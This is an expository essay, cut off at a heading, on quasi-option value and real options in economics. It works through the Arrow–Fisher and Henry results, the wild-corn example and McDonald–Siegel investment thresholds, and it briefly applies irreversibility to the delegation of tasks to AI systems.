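# Quasi-option value and the case for keeping choices reversible

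## Irreversible choices, uncertainty and later learning

In economics, quasi-option value is the value of being able to learn before deciding whether to take an irreversible step, given that the decision-maker does not take it now. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the concept in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry arrived at it independently that year. All three were thinking of land that development would permanently alter. Economists have since applied the idea to tropical forests, genetically modified crops and climate policy, and a few recent papers apply it to artificial intelligence.

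A planner must decide whether to flood a valley for a hydroelectric dam. She can estimate the value of the electricity fairly well, but she is much less sure what the valley will be worth in ten years, because nobody has surveyed its plants and the public's taste for wild places may grow or fade. A wild area can be worth more than it appears. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, cite a wild perennial relative of corn found in a remote part of Mexico slated for development. If breeders could cross it with the domestic crop, American farmers might save about $4 billion a year on seed and ploughing, though Fisher and Krutilla call this figure highly conjectural.

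The standard tool for her decision is expected net present value: the probability-weighted, discounted benefits of a project minus its costs, compared with never doing it. In symbols,

$$\text{ENPV}=\sum_{t}\frac{E[B_t-C_t]}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $B_t$ and $C_t$ are the benefits and costs in year $t$, $E$ takes their average weighted by probability, and $r$ is the discount rate, which makes a later benefit count for less than an early one. At 3 percent, 100 received in ten years counts as about 74 today. The costs should include whatever the valley would have given people had it stayed dry. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, complained that benefit-cost studies generally left this item out.

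Suppose a planner can dam a valley now or in ten years. The figures in this example are invented, and all are present values in millions. A dam built now is worth 120 after construction costs. A dam built in ten years is worth 80, because a decade of electricity is lost. The dry valley is worth 10 over the coming decade. After that, it is worth 160 if a survey already under way finds something precious and 20 if it does not, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

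| Choice | Survey finds something precious | Survey finds nothing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Never build | 170 | 30 | 100 |
| Wait ten years, then choose | 170 (keep the valley) | 90 (build) | 130 |

When analysts calculate expected net present value, they ordinarily compare the first row with the second. The dam comes out ahead by 20, so the planner builds it. This comparison leaves out the third row, which has the highest value of the three. According to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis, most cost-benefit studies would make this now-or-never comparison.

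Without the survey, the planner would reach the second decade knowing only that the valley is worth 90 on average, against 80 for a late dam, so she would keep it, for a total of 100. The prospect of the survey raises the value of leaving the valley dry from 100 to 130, and this increase of 30 is the quasi-option value. Her net gain from waiting is only 10, because without the survey, leaving the valley dry is worth 20 less than building the dam immediately. A large enough benefit from building now can outweigh the quasi-option value. If the immediate dam had been worth 135, she should have built it at once, even though the quasi-option value would still have been 30.

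### What the result needs

The planner's extra 30 disappears if there is no uncertainty, no irreversibility or no prospect of learning, though for a different reason in each case.

If she already knew what the valley would be worth, she would learn nothing by waiting. She would keep it if the value were 160 and build today if it were 20. Irreversibility can still matter to a planner with no uncertainty. Fisher and colleagues modelled a society that chooses how much land to develop over time. They found that it should sometimes hold back from development that today's benefits would justify, because it will soon want less land developed and be unable to reverse what it has done. But an ordinary calculation that runs far enough into the future already captures this.

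Now suppose the uncertainty remains but the step is reversible, so at the end of the decade she can drain the reservoir, recover what remains of her outlay, and find the valley as it was. Building now earns 40 in the first decade (the difference between an early dam and a late one), and afterwards she picks the better use, worth 160 or 80 with even odds. The total is 160, compared with 130 from waiting. She learns as much as before, but she can use the knowledge equally well from either starting point, so it gives neither an advantage. She therefore needs to compare only the first ten years, when the reservoir earns 40 and the valley 10. Fisher and colleagues find the same in their own model. If investment were costlessly reversible, the best policy would be "myopic", looking only at current benefits and costs. They remark that much of the conflict between preservation and development would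 then vanish.

The OECD chapter states that delaying a decision has no benefit if ignorance cannot be resolved. Even deep ignorance is therefore not, by itself, a reason to wait. For delay to be useful, the knowledge must also come in time and be capable of changing the decision. If the disappointing survey result meant the valley was worth 85 rather than 20, the planner would keep it whatever the survey found, so the survey would be worth nothing to her.

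The example also assumes learning by waiting, meaning that knowledge arrives with time whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Krutilla call this a very important assumption of their model. They defend it for endangered habitats, where the relevant facts come from research on living species and not from clearing their land, but it can easily be false elsewhere.

### Degrees of irreversibility

In this report, an irreversible choice is one that people cannot undo later, or can undo only by giving up more than they would gain. The second condition matters more in practice, and it makes reversibility a matter of degree.

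Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, gives a way to make the degrees exact, which he takes from the economists Jones and Ostroy. Let $C(x,x')$ be the cost of moving from position $x$ to position $x'$. The positions that someone at $x$ can reach for an outlay of at most $k$ are

$$G(x,k)=\{x' : C(x,x')\le k\}.$$

Let $G(x,k)$ be the set of positions reachable from position $x$ with budget $k$. Position $x$ is more flexible than position $y$ if $G(x,k)$ contains everything in $G(y,k)$ for every budget and in every state of the world. A dry valley can become a reservoir for the price of a dam, but no budget can restore the original valley. The definition leaves many pairs of positions unranked. For example, if one position allows only small, cheap corrections and another only large, expensive ones, neither is more flexible.

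Choices are hardest to reverse when the barrier is physical. Fisher and Krutilla compare two uses of the geysers in Yellowstone National Park. A law protects them for visitors, and a legislature could repeal it. A geothermal power station would draw off the superheated water until the underground pressure fell and the eruptions stopped, and no known technique would restart them. Dams are only partly reversible. Engineers can remove the wall, but the sediment behind it stays, and a different ecosystem grows on top. A clear-cut forest may grow back unaided, though in many cases this takes centuries.

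Whether regrowth counts as restoration depends partly on who is judging. Second-growth woodland may satisfy a family looking for a campsite, but not a botanist who needs undisturbed soil. Fisher and Krutilla liken the demand for untouched wilderness to the demand for authentic paintings, whose price collapses at the mere suspicion of forgery even though many museum visitors could not tell a master's work from a good copy.

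An investment is financially irreversible when nobody can recover the money spent on it. A manufacturer who makes too many goods this month can make fewer next month, but if he builds too large a factory, he is stuck with it. That is serious for him, but Fisher and Krutilla think most such mistakes are negligible for the economy as a whole. They compare these mistakes to the death of one animal in a healthy population. Losing the last breeding pair is worse, because the information needed to produce more animals is lost too. They see the same kind of loss when a craft dies out.

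In institutions, a choice can be hard to reverse because no one has the power to reverse it, rather than because of nature or sunk costs. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how societies govern AI, uses the term "retained option value" for the practical scope to change course after committing resources. An advisory panel may find a fault in a public body's AI system, but the body will carry on as before if the findings never reach whoever controls the contract. The review offers retained option value as a qualitative concept, so it gives no number to compare with the planner's 30, but it does suggest checking whether any official can act on bad news.

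### Weisbrod's option value and Krutilla's argument

Quasi-option value is easily confused with option value, an older idea. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, considered goods that people buy individually but whose availability matters to a wider public, and argued that subsidies may sometimes serve social welfare when private firms cannot supply these goods at a profit. The usual example is a park, because people who may never visit it might still pay something to keep the chance of visiting.

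Later economists defined option value more precisely. Suppose someone has an even chance of wanting to visit, and a visit would be worth 100 more to her than she pays for it. Her expected surplus is 50. If she would pay up to 55 now for guaranteed access, whether or not she goes, then 55 is her option price and the remaining 5 is Weisbrod's option value. It exists because she dislikes risk. Option value can also be negative. Fisher and Krutilla explain that this can happen because preserving a river carries risks too, such as floods and power failures, and a risk-averse person may mind those more than the risk of losing access to the river.

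Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion. The planner with the valley weighted each outcome only by its probability, and she still did better by waiting because she could then act on the survey. This makes the 1974 result the more useful of the two for public decisions, because it does not require estimating how risk-averse the public is. The terminology has never been settled. Fisher and Krutilla, for instance, call the Arrow–Fisher quantity simply "option value".

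In 1967 John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, published "Conservation Reconsidered", which gave the subject its setting in the choice between preserving and developing natural land. According to Banzhaf's history of Krutilla's thought, part of the article's case was that preserved land can still be developed later, while development destroys the landscape for good. Krutilla added that technology keeps finding substitutes for timber, ore and power, but markets do little to supply unspoiled country, so the value of unique places was likely to rise relative to the value of what developers could extract from them. Only the first point leads to quasi-option value, because the second concerns a trend that would hold even if nobody expected to learn anything.

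Krutilla (1967) also warned, in a short piece for the institute's magazine, about making decisions one at a time. If a public agency follows the majority's taste in each case, every choice may look reasonable, but the unique places will eventually disappear one by one. Aldo Leopold, the forester and ecologist, had earlier made a similar point with the example of six vacant lots where a neighbourhood's children play ball. He said that building houses on the first five might pass for development, but building one on the last would be stupidity.

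### The question about AI

Delegation, which here means handing an AI system a task or decision that people used to carry out, raises the same difficulty about separate decisions. If one insurer lets a model settle claims, little changes outside the firm, but if every insurer does so, the industry may stop training people who can judge a claim. That would be a structural effect, meaning a change in how a society, market or institution works that results from many separate decisions. A disposition is an AI system's settled tendency, produced by its training or instructions, to act in a certain way, such as regularly steering users towards arrangements they can later undo.

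Some authors have already applied irreversibility to this area, though not always in the same sense. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models a firm that gives each task to a human or a machine, whichever has the lower risk-adjusted cost. It derives an "irreversibility of automation", meaning that once the machine is cheaper, the task does not return to the human as long as human costs and institutional constraints stay fixed. But the result assumes negligible switching costs, so on Graham-Tomasi's definition the firm is in a perfectly flexible position. It could give the task back to a person but doesn't want to. The troubling case is the opposite one, in which the firm regrets the handover but the people who knew the work have left.

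*Metis AI* (2026) applies Arrow and Fisher's argument to AI. It claims that expected-value optimisation, which it says underlies most AI design, will systematically undervalue keeping options open because it treats a decision as a single calculation. This criticism applies to one-shot calculations, but not to expected-value optimisation in general. The planner's 130 is itself an expected value, which she reached by including the later decision. A system that optimises over the whole sequence of choices would include that decision too.

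A harder question is whether an AI system that cannot predict the social effects of a handover still has reason to prefer one that people can undo. The planner had figures of 160 and 20, even odds, and a survey on its way. If she had known only that flooding is permanent and that a survey was coming, she could still have said that the option to learn counts in favour of the dry valley, if it counts at all. Fisher and Krutilla prove, under the assumptions of their model, that the value of this option is never negative. But she could not have said whether it was worth more than the 20 she would give up to keep it.

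## The Arrow–Fisher and Henry results

The proof that the option to learn never counts against preservation is short. It grew out of an objection by the economist Allen Kneese, who had reviewed studies of pollution damage and complained that they treated a matter of probability as if it were certain. Arrow and Fisher quoted him in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and found that, in certain important cases, accounting for uncertainty lowers the net benefits of an activity with environmental costs, so an efficient policy will generally restrict that activity to some degree. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the argument in Hanemann's notation, which is easier to follow than the original.

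### A model with two periods

A planner controls a tract of wild land and decides how much of it to develop now and how much later. Call the whole tract 1, the share she develops now $d_1$, and the further share she develops in the second period $d_2$. Because nobody can undo development, $d_2$ cannot be negative:

$$d_1\ge 0,\qquad d_2\ge 0,\qquad d_1+d_2\le 1.$$

She knows the first-period benefits, $B_1(d_1)$. The second-period benefits, $B_2(d_1+d_2,\theta)$, depend on the total she has developed and on $\theta$, a random variable representing what she does not yet know, such as the medical value of a plant that grows on the tract. Both functions include the benefits from the wild and developed parts of the tract. $B_2(0,\theta)$ is the later value of the tract if it is fully preserved, and $B_2(1,\theta)$ is its later value if it is fully developed. Fisher and Hanemann treat second-period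 benefits as present values, so the discount rate does not appear in the formulas.

The planner wants the highest expected total benefit over both periods. She can measure benefits in money or in utility, and using utility lets the model also cover a planner who dislikes risk.

Fisher and Hanemann also assume that benefits rise or fall in a straight line as she develops more land. A straight line is always highest at one end, so she only has to compare developing none of the tract ($d_1=0$) with developing all of it ($d_1=1$).

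Now suppose she will learn nothing about $\theta$ before the second period. She may as well settle both decisions today, and the value of choosing $d_1$ is

$$V^*(d_1)=B_1(d_1)+\max_{d_2}E\big[B_2(d_1+d_2,\theta)\big].$$

If she will instead learn the true $\theta$ before she has to choose $d_2$, the value is

$$\hat V(d_1)=B_1(d_1)+E\Big[\max_{d_2}B_2(d_1+d_2,\theta)\Big].$$

The formulas contain the same terms and differ only in the order of $E$ and $\max$. A planner who learns nothing averages over the possible futures and then picks one plan for all of them. A planner who learns $\theta$ picks the best plan for each future, and the average comes afterwards.

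### Why learning cannot lower the value of preserving

If she preserves the whole tract now, she can still do either thing with it later. The two values become

$$V^*(0)=B_1(0)+\max\big\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\}$$

$$\hat V(0)=B_1(0)+E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}\big].$$

Jensen's inequality settles which is larger. A function $f$ is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points, and the inequality states that for such a function the average of the outputs is at least the output of the average: $E[f(X)]\ge f(E[X])$. Taking the larger of two numbers is a convex function of those numbers. Therefore

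$$\text{QOV}=\hat V(0)-V^*(0)\ge 0,$$

where QOV is the quasi-option value.

The same conclusion follows without the theorem. For every $\theta$, the larger of the two land values is at least $B_2(0,\theta)$ and at least $B_2(1,\theta)$. Its average is therefore at least $E[B_2(0,\theta)]$ and at least $E[B_2(1,\theta)]$, so it is at least the greater of the two. The quasi-option value is zero only when one use of the land is at least as good as the other in every possible future, because then no news would change her mind.

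This argument never mentions how likely the various futures are, which is why the planner can be sure of the sign without a forecast.

If she develops the whole tract now, she has nothing left to decide. She may still find out what the wild land would have been worth, but she can do nothing with the news. Her later benefits are $E[B_2(1,\theta)]$ in either case, so

$$V^*(1)=\hat V(1)=B_1(1)+E[B_2(1,\theta)].$$

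Learning raises the value of preserving, or leaves it alone, and has no effect on the value of developing. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\hat V(0)-\hat V(1)=\big[V^*(0)-V^*(1)\big]+\text{QOV}.$$

The prospect of learning never leads a planner to approve a project she would otherwise have rejected, but it does lead her to postpone some that she would otherwise have approved. Someone who expects to learn more should therefore commit less to the irreversible option today, a result known as the irreversibility effect.

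According to Fisher and Krutilla, Arrow and Fisher's original derivation began with a planner who ignores the prospect of learning and compares $V^*(0)$ with $V^*(1)$. Arrow and Fisher looked for the subsidy to preservation that would lead her to the right decision. Developing has the same value whether or not she accounts for learning, so the subsidy equals $\hat V(0)-V^*(0)$. A tax of the same size on development would work equally well.

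### An example with numbers

Suppose developed land will be worth 60 next period. Preserved land will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances.

| Choice now | If preserved land is worth 0 | If preserved land is worth 100 | Expected value next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Preserve, learn nothing, then develop | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Preserve, learn, then choose | 60 (develop) | 100 (keep) | 80 |

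Preserved land is worth 50 on average, so a planner who has preserved it and learned nothing will develop it next period for 60. If she learns the land's value first, she develops it in the bad case and keeps it in the good one, for an average of 80. The quasi-option value is the difference between 80 and 60, which is 20. Developing now also gives her 60 next period, so it is the better choice only if it earns her more than 20 extra today.

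The 20 is an average of regrets. Half the time, a planner who had developed at once would be left with 60 when she could have had 100. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, derives the general formula for two possible outcomes. The extra benefit that development must show today is

$$\alpha\,q\,(P_H-D),$$

where $q$ is the chance that preserved land turns out to have its high value $P_H$, $D$ is the value of developed land, and $\alpha$ is the discount factor. With values already discounted, this is $0.5\times(100-60)=20$. The low value of preserved land does not appear in the formula. If the bad outcome were a loss of 200 rather than 0, the answer would still be 20, because in that case she would develop the land and never suffer the loss.

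Imperfect knowledge is worth less than perfect knowledge, and sometimes it is worth nothing. Suppose a survey of the land is right four times in five. A favourable report raises the expected value of preserved land to 80, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 20. She keeps the land after the first and develops it after the second, which gives an average of 70 and a quasi-option value of 10. If the survey is right only three times in five, a favourable report raises the expected value to 60, which is no better than developing, so she gains nothing from the survey. Graham-Tomasi's 1993 review sets out the general rule that a more informative source never lowers the expected payoff of someone who makes the best use of it.

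In the first version of the example, the quasi-option value equals the extra that development must earn today. This extra is the reversibility premium, the additional present benefit an irreversible option must offer before it beats a reversible one. The two can differ. If the chance that preserved land is worth 100 rises to 70 percent, its average value is 70, and even a planner who will learn nothing would now keep it. With learning, preserving is worth $0.7\times100+0.3\times60=88$. The quasi-option value is 18, but developing now must earn 28 extra today, since it gives only 60 next period. Of that 28, the planner would have required 10 without any prospect of learning, simply because preserved land is the better bet. In general,

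$$\text{QOV}=E\big[\max\{0,\Delta\}\big]-\max\{0,E[\Delta]\},\qquad \Delta=B_2(0,\theta)-B_2(1,\theta).$$

The first term is the premium with learning and the second is the premium without it. Fisher and Hanemann use this decomposition and describe both terms as corrections for a planner who looks only at today's benefits and costs.

### Henry's ring road

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a planned ring road around Paris, which raised the question of whether to destroy public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions more often than she should, even if she is risk-neutral.

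For example, if the numbers above describe a forest and a road through it, a planner who replaces "0 or 100" with 50 sees a forest worth 50 and a road worth 60, and finds no reason to wait. She will approve the road if it brings any extra benefit today, when she should require a benefit of more than 20.

She cannot make the opposite mistake, at least in this model, because averaging gives the correct value for building and can only understate the value of waiting. An agency that uses averages to evaluate a hundred roads will therefore cut down too many forests, since its errors will not cancel out.

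Henry used the term "irreversibility effect." According to Graham-Tomasi, he meant the fall in the expected net benefits of development when an analyst allows for uncertainty and learning rather than treating everything as certain. Arrow and Fisher likewise described quasi-option value as a reduction in the net benefits of development. Other economists, including Krutilla and Fisher, defined quasi-option value as the correction that leads a planner who ignores learning to the right decision. These are different ideas, though the difference is easy to miss when development is all-or-nothing.

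### The wild corn

Fisher and Hanemann tried to estimate the option's value in dollars, using a wild relative of corn from Mexico. Botanists found the plant, a form of teosinte, in a deliberate search high in the Sierra de Manantlán in Jalisco. It is perennial and immune to several major corn viruses, but Fisher and Hanemann consider only the benefit of not having to replant.

Fisher and Hanemann begin with a simple model of the American corn market. Buyers want $23.7-8.6p$ billion bushels a year at a price of $p$ dollars a bushel, and growers supply $-420+213.2p$, which means they supply nothing below about $1.97 a bushel. A successful new crop would lower growers' costs and change the supply to $-\theta+213.2p$, with $\theta$ below 420. In the best case Fisher and Hanemann allow, the new crop would lower the threshold to $1.25, and growers and consumers together would gain $6.82 billion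 a year. They make similar assumptions about the returns from developing the land.

| | Preserve the land | Develop the land |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive benefit | 25 percent | 90 percent |
| Largest possible benefit | $6.82 billion | $7 billion |
| Expected future benefit | $0.763 billion | $3.111 billion |

On average, development yields about four times as much as preservation. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop as soon as it offered any gain today. But the quasi-option value is $0.328 billion, so she should wait unless developing now yields at least that much more than preserving. That is roughly a tenth of what she expects development to yield later. Part of the quasi-option value does not depend on the corn, because development has a one-in-ten chance of losing money, and a planner who had waited could avoid that loss too.

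The example shows that an unlikely discovery can be worth waiting for, but nobody should use its result as an estimate. Fisher and Hanemann chose the 25 and 90 percent figures themselves, and they call the case partly hypothetical. They also admit to "cheating", since the plant had already been found when they wrote. They suggest reading the result as the quasi-option value in 1976, the year before the plant's discovery. Someone deciding what to do with such a place would first need an inventory of what lives there and some guess at the odds that any of it will prove useful.

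Even after the discovery, breeders did not know whether they could produce a cheaper crop. Fisher and Krutilla note that a perennial corn might yield less than the best hybrids and need more weedkiller, although less ploughing would probably reduce erosion.

### A conditional value of information

Quasi-option value resembles an older concept in decision theory, the value of information, which is the difference between the best a planner can expect with the information and the best she can expect without it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the two concepts differ. In a joint paper, he and Fisher describe quasi-option value as a conditional value of information, meaning what learning is worth if the planner does not develop first.

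The difference shows up when the benefit of developing today changes. The other values stay the same as in the original example, with even odds of 0 and 100.

| Extra benefit today from developing | Best choice without learning | Best choice with learning | Value of information | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | Preserve | Preserve | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | Develop | Preserve | 8 | 20 |
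| 30 | Develop | Develop | 0 | 20 |

If developing would earn 12 extra today, a planner without the survey develops and expects 72 in all. With the survey, she preserves the land and expects 80, so she should pay up to 8 for it, although the quasi-option value is 20. If developing would earn 30 extra, she develops with or without the survey, so it is worthless to her. The quasi-option value is still 20, because it measures what learning would add if she preserved the land. It is never smaller than the value of information, and the two are equal when she would preserve the land even without the survey. Jon Conrad had equated them in 1980. Graham-Tomasi explains that Conrad's example supported this only because he had implicitly assumed no development at the start, with or without learning.

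The last row also clears up a dispute about the sign of quasi-option value. A. M. Freeman argued in 1984 that it need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that he had calculated the net advantage of preserving, $\hat V(0)-\hat V(1)$, and mislabeled it quasi-option value. In the last row that advantage is $80-90=-10$, so she should develop. Fisher and Hanemann point out that Arrow and Fisher never denied that this advantage could be negative.

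The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value differently from Hanemann, as the amount by which waiting beats the better of two immediate commitments, to develop now or to preserve for ever. This definition gives 8 rather than 20 in the second row, and is closer to the Dixit–Pindyck option value from the theory of investment. Published figures are comparable only if they use the same definition.

Because quasi-option value is a value of information, Fisher and Hanemann suggest that an analyst could ask the decision-maker how much she would pay, supposing she does not develop now, for knowledge that arrives before the later decision. They concede that the question is complicated, though they would put it to an expert planner rather than to the public. The answer may also depend on the wording, because a planner who does not regard money as a perfect substitute for wild land could require more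 money to go without the knowledge than she would pay to get it.

### What the proof assumes

The irreversibility effect, in the form proved above, needs three assumptions.

1. The planner develops all of the land or none of it. Linear benefits lead her to do this even if she is free to choose an amount in between. Quasi-option value would be non-negative without this assumption, since Jensen's inequality works for any fixed amount of early development. What can fail, when she may choose any fraction, is the conclusion that she should develop less.

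2. Only one of the options is irreversible. Preserving the land costs her the benefits she could have had in the meantime, but it does not stop her from developing later. If preserving also closed off development for ever, she could not use the news whichever she chose, and the quasi-option value would be zero.

3. What she learns does not depend on what she develops. A company that must drill to discover whether a field holds oil gains no knowledge by leaving it alone, so the proof does not apply to it.

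Fisher and Krutilla relax the first assumption by dividing a large tract into parcels, each with its own linear benefits, and asking the all-or-nothing question for each parcel in turn. The prospect of learning then reduces the number of parcels the planner should develop. This requires the benefits of one parcel not to depend on what happens to its neighbours, which Fisher and Krutilla find less plausible than the rest. A stretch of marsh, for example, may be worth little to birds once someone has drained the land around it.

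The model also assumes that information is free. Fisher and Hanemann acknowledge in their 1985 paper that this is unrealistic, because somebody usually has to pay for research. They argue that their conclusion about quasi-option value still holds. If the research costs more than the information is worth, the planner should not commission it, and she then has no new information to wait for.

### Counting the value only once

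Quasi-option value corrects a calculation that ignores learning. If a planner puts the later value of preserved land at 60 because she ignored learning, adding 20 corrects her estimate.

The ordinary now-or-never calculation needs a larger correction, because it values preserved land at its average of 50 and also ignores the possibility of developing later. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that developing now is worthwhile only if its net present value on this calculation exceeds the quasi-option value plus the simple option value, which is the value of still being able to do the project later with no new information. In the example, the simple option value is 10, the difference between developing next period for 60 and keeping the land for 50. Adding the quasi-option value of 20 gives 30. If developing earns 12 extra today, its net present value on the now-or-never calculation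 is 22, which is positive but less than 30, so she should wait.

But suppose she works through the whole sequence of decisions, including what she would do after each possible survey result. She then values preserving at 80, which already includes the 20. If she has read that irreversible projects should bear an extra charge and adds another 20, she will value preserving at 100. She will then reject a project that earns 30 extra today and is worth 90 in all, although accepting it would leave her 10 better off.

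Analysts can make the same mistake when they list environmental benefits. Economists divide a forest's value into components, such as the value of using it and the value people place on its existence, and add them up to get its total economic value. According to the OECD chapter, quasi-option value is not one of these components, although it often appears in the literature as one. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman on this point. A properly structured analysis of the decision produces quasi-option value, so an analyst cannot estimate it separately and feed it in. The planner has to work out the 80 before she can find the 20, and the 80 is enough for her to decide. The 20 is still useful for judging how far an earlier study went wrong by leaving out learning.

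## Real options and the value of waiting

A company that can postpone building a factory faces much the same choice as the planner with her land. It cannot get its money back once it has built, and the longer it waits, the more it learns about what the factory would earn. In the 1980s economists began to study this problem with tools from finance, mostly separately from the work on forests and dams. They call the opportunity to invest now or later a real option, because it concerns physical assets rather than securities. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* brought the approach to a wide audience.

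A financial call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. If the share rises above that price, she can buy it and gain the difference. If it doesn't, she lets the option go and loses only what she paid for it. For a company with an investment opportunity, the cost of the project is like the exercise price and the finished project is like the share. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that companies get such opportunities from patents, land and natural resources, or from their own expertise and reputation. A company that invests gives up its option, so it should count the option's value as part of the cost of investing.

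Pindyck's example is a factory that costs 800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for 100 today. Next year the price will move to 150 or 50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent. If the company builds now, its expected revenue is 100 a year starting immediately, with a present value of 1,100. The net present value is therefore 300, and by the ordinary rule the company should build.

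But suppose the company waits a year and builds only if the price rises. It then has an even chance of paying 800 for a factory worth 1,650. This prospect is worth 386 today, 86 more than building now. That difference is the Dixit–Pindyck option value, the gain from being able to choose now or later, with learning, instead of now or never. If the company had to choose now or never, it should build.

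Pindyck also derives the 386 using the method traders use to price options. Next year the opportunity will be worth 850 if the price rises and nothing if it falls. Suppose its owner also borrows 8.5 widgets and sells them. Replacing them will cost 1,275 at the high price or 425 at the low one, so she ends up 425 behind in either case. Her combined position carries no risk, so it must earn the same return as any other riskless asset, which is possible only if the opportunity is worth 386 today. This method avoids having to estimate how much the owners dislike risk, but it requires a traded asset whose price moves with the value of the project, and no such asset exists for an unsurveyed valley.

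### Only bad news makes waiting valuable

By waiting, the company loses 100 in sales this year but saves 73 in interest by keeping its 800 for another year, so the delay costs it about 27. In return, it avoids paying 800 for a factory worth only 550 if the price falls. That loss of 250 would have an even chance of happening a year from now, so avoiding it is worth about 114 today. The 86 is the difference between this benefit and the cost of the delay.

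The high price does not affect the advantage of waiting. If the price of widgets might rise to 1,500 instead of 150, building now would be worth far more, but waiting would still be better by 86. The company will own the factory after good news whether it builds now or waits, so it gains nothing from hearing the good news before it builds. If the low price were 30 instead of 50, though, the advantage of waiting would rise to 186.

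Ben Bernanke proved this in general in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), a working paper that became a journal article in 1983. He showed that a company should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the next news will make it regret investing, multiplied by the average size of that regret. Graham-Tomasi's formula for the land works the same way, because the bad news for someone who has already developed a forest is that it would have been precious.

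A project's net present value is a poor guide to when to start it. Bernanke notes that it can be right to go ahead with a project that has a small positive value and defer one with a very large value, if bad news about the second may arrive.

He used the theory to explain why investment sometimes collapses. When oil exporters form a cartel, firms in an importing country don't know how long it will last. They will regret buying energy-saving machinery if the cartel breaks up, and machinery that uses a lot of energy if it survives. Many will buy neither until they know more, even if either looks better on average than holding on to their money.

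### How far value must exceed cost

The widget price changes once and then stays fixed, but most prices keep changing. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982; journal version 1986) models a project whose value also keeps changing. Its opening example is a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can build the canal at any time but can never restore the ecology afterwards.

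Let $V$ be the present value of what the project would earn if the company built it today, and $I$ its cost. McDonald and Siegel assume that $V$ follows geometric Brownian motion:

$$\frac{dV}{V}=g\,dt+\sigma\,dz.$$

Over a short time $dt$, the project's value $V$ grows at an average rate $g$, and a random shock $dz$ pushes it up or down. The volatility $\sigma$ measures the size of these shocks and is roughly the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in $V$. The company knows the project's current value but not its future value.

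Its best policy is to choose a trigger value $C$ and invest when $V$ first reaches it, for a gain of $C-I$. A higher trigger brings a larger gain, but the company will probably wait longer for it. McDonald and Siegel show that a payment of 1 at the moment $V$ reaches $C$ is worth $(V/C)^k$ today, where $k$ is a number greater than 1. The opportunity is therefore worth

$$(C-I)\left(\frac{V}{C}\right)^k.$$

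The trigger that makes this as large as possible is

$$V^*=\frac{k}{k-1}\,I,$$

with

$$k=\frac12-\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}-\frac12\right)^2+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}.$$

In this formula, $r$ is the riskless interest rate and $\delta$ is the payout rate, the share of the project's value that the company gives up each year it waits to invest. For a block of flats, $\delta$ is the yearly rent after expenses, divided by the value of the building. If the company is risk-neutral, $\delta=r-g$. The payout rate must be positive, because a company that lost nothing by waiting would never invest.

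Suppose that the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4 percent. The terms in $r-\delta$ drop out, and at a volatility of 20 percent

$$k=\frac12+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{0.08}{0.04}}=2.$$

The company should then wait until the project is worth twice its cost, which makes the reversibility premium equal to the cost. If the project is worth only its cost today, building it now would gain nothing, but the opportunity to build it is still worth 25 cents per dollar of cost.

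| Volatility | $k$ | Value needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 20 percent | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 30 percent | 1.57 | 2.76 |
| 40 percent | 1.37 | 3.73 |

A higher payout rate lowers the threshold because an investor who waits forgoes more income. If the payout rate is 8 percent, the interest rate is still 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent, the threshold is only 1.39 times the cost of the investment.

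Economists have drawn opposite conclusions about interest rates from this formula. Pindyck holds the payout rate fixed and finds that a higher interest rate raises the threshold, because it lowers the present value of a cost paid later. At 8 percent interest, the threshold rises from 2 to 2.78. McDonald and Siegel hold the growth rate fixed, so the payout rate rises with the interest rate and the threshold falls to 1.64. The effect of interest rates on waiting therefore depends on which assumption fits the project.

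Competition also makes waiting less attractive. McDonald and Siegel consider an inventor whose product may suddenly become worthless because a competitor brings out a better one. If she is risk-neutral, the yearly chance of this has the same effect as an equal rise in the interest rate with growth held fixed, so a 4 percent chance would also lower her threshold from 2 to 1.64. Pindyck notes that a company sometimes has to invest quickly to keep a rival out, and then it may have no option to wait.

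### Estimating volatility

The threshold depends heavily on the estimate of volatility. If the interest and payout rates are both 4 percent, a firm should invest in a project worth two and a half times its cost when volatility is 20 percent, but wait when it is 40 percent. An analyst can estimate volatility for a copper mine or an oil field from decades of prices and from futures markets, but a new product has no such record. Pindyck adds that if no traded asset moves with the project's value, the theory provides no way to find the correct discount rate.

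The planner in the two-period model knew the sign of the quasi-option value without a forecast. A company that uses the threshold formula can also calculate the value's size, but only by assuming a particular kind of random movement and quantifying it. McDonald and Siegel say the assumption of geometric Brownian motion is crucial to their formulas.

### A test on copper mines

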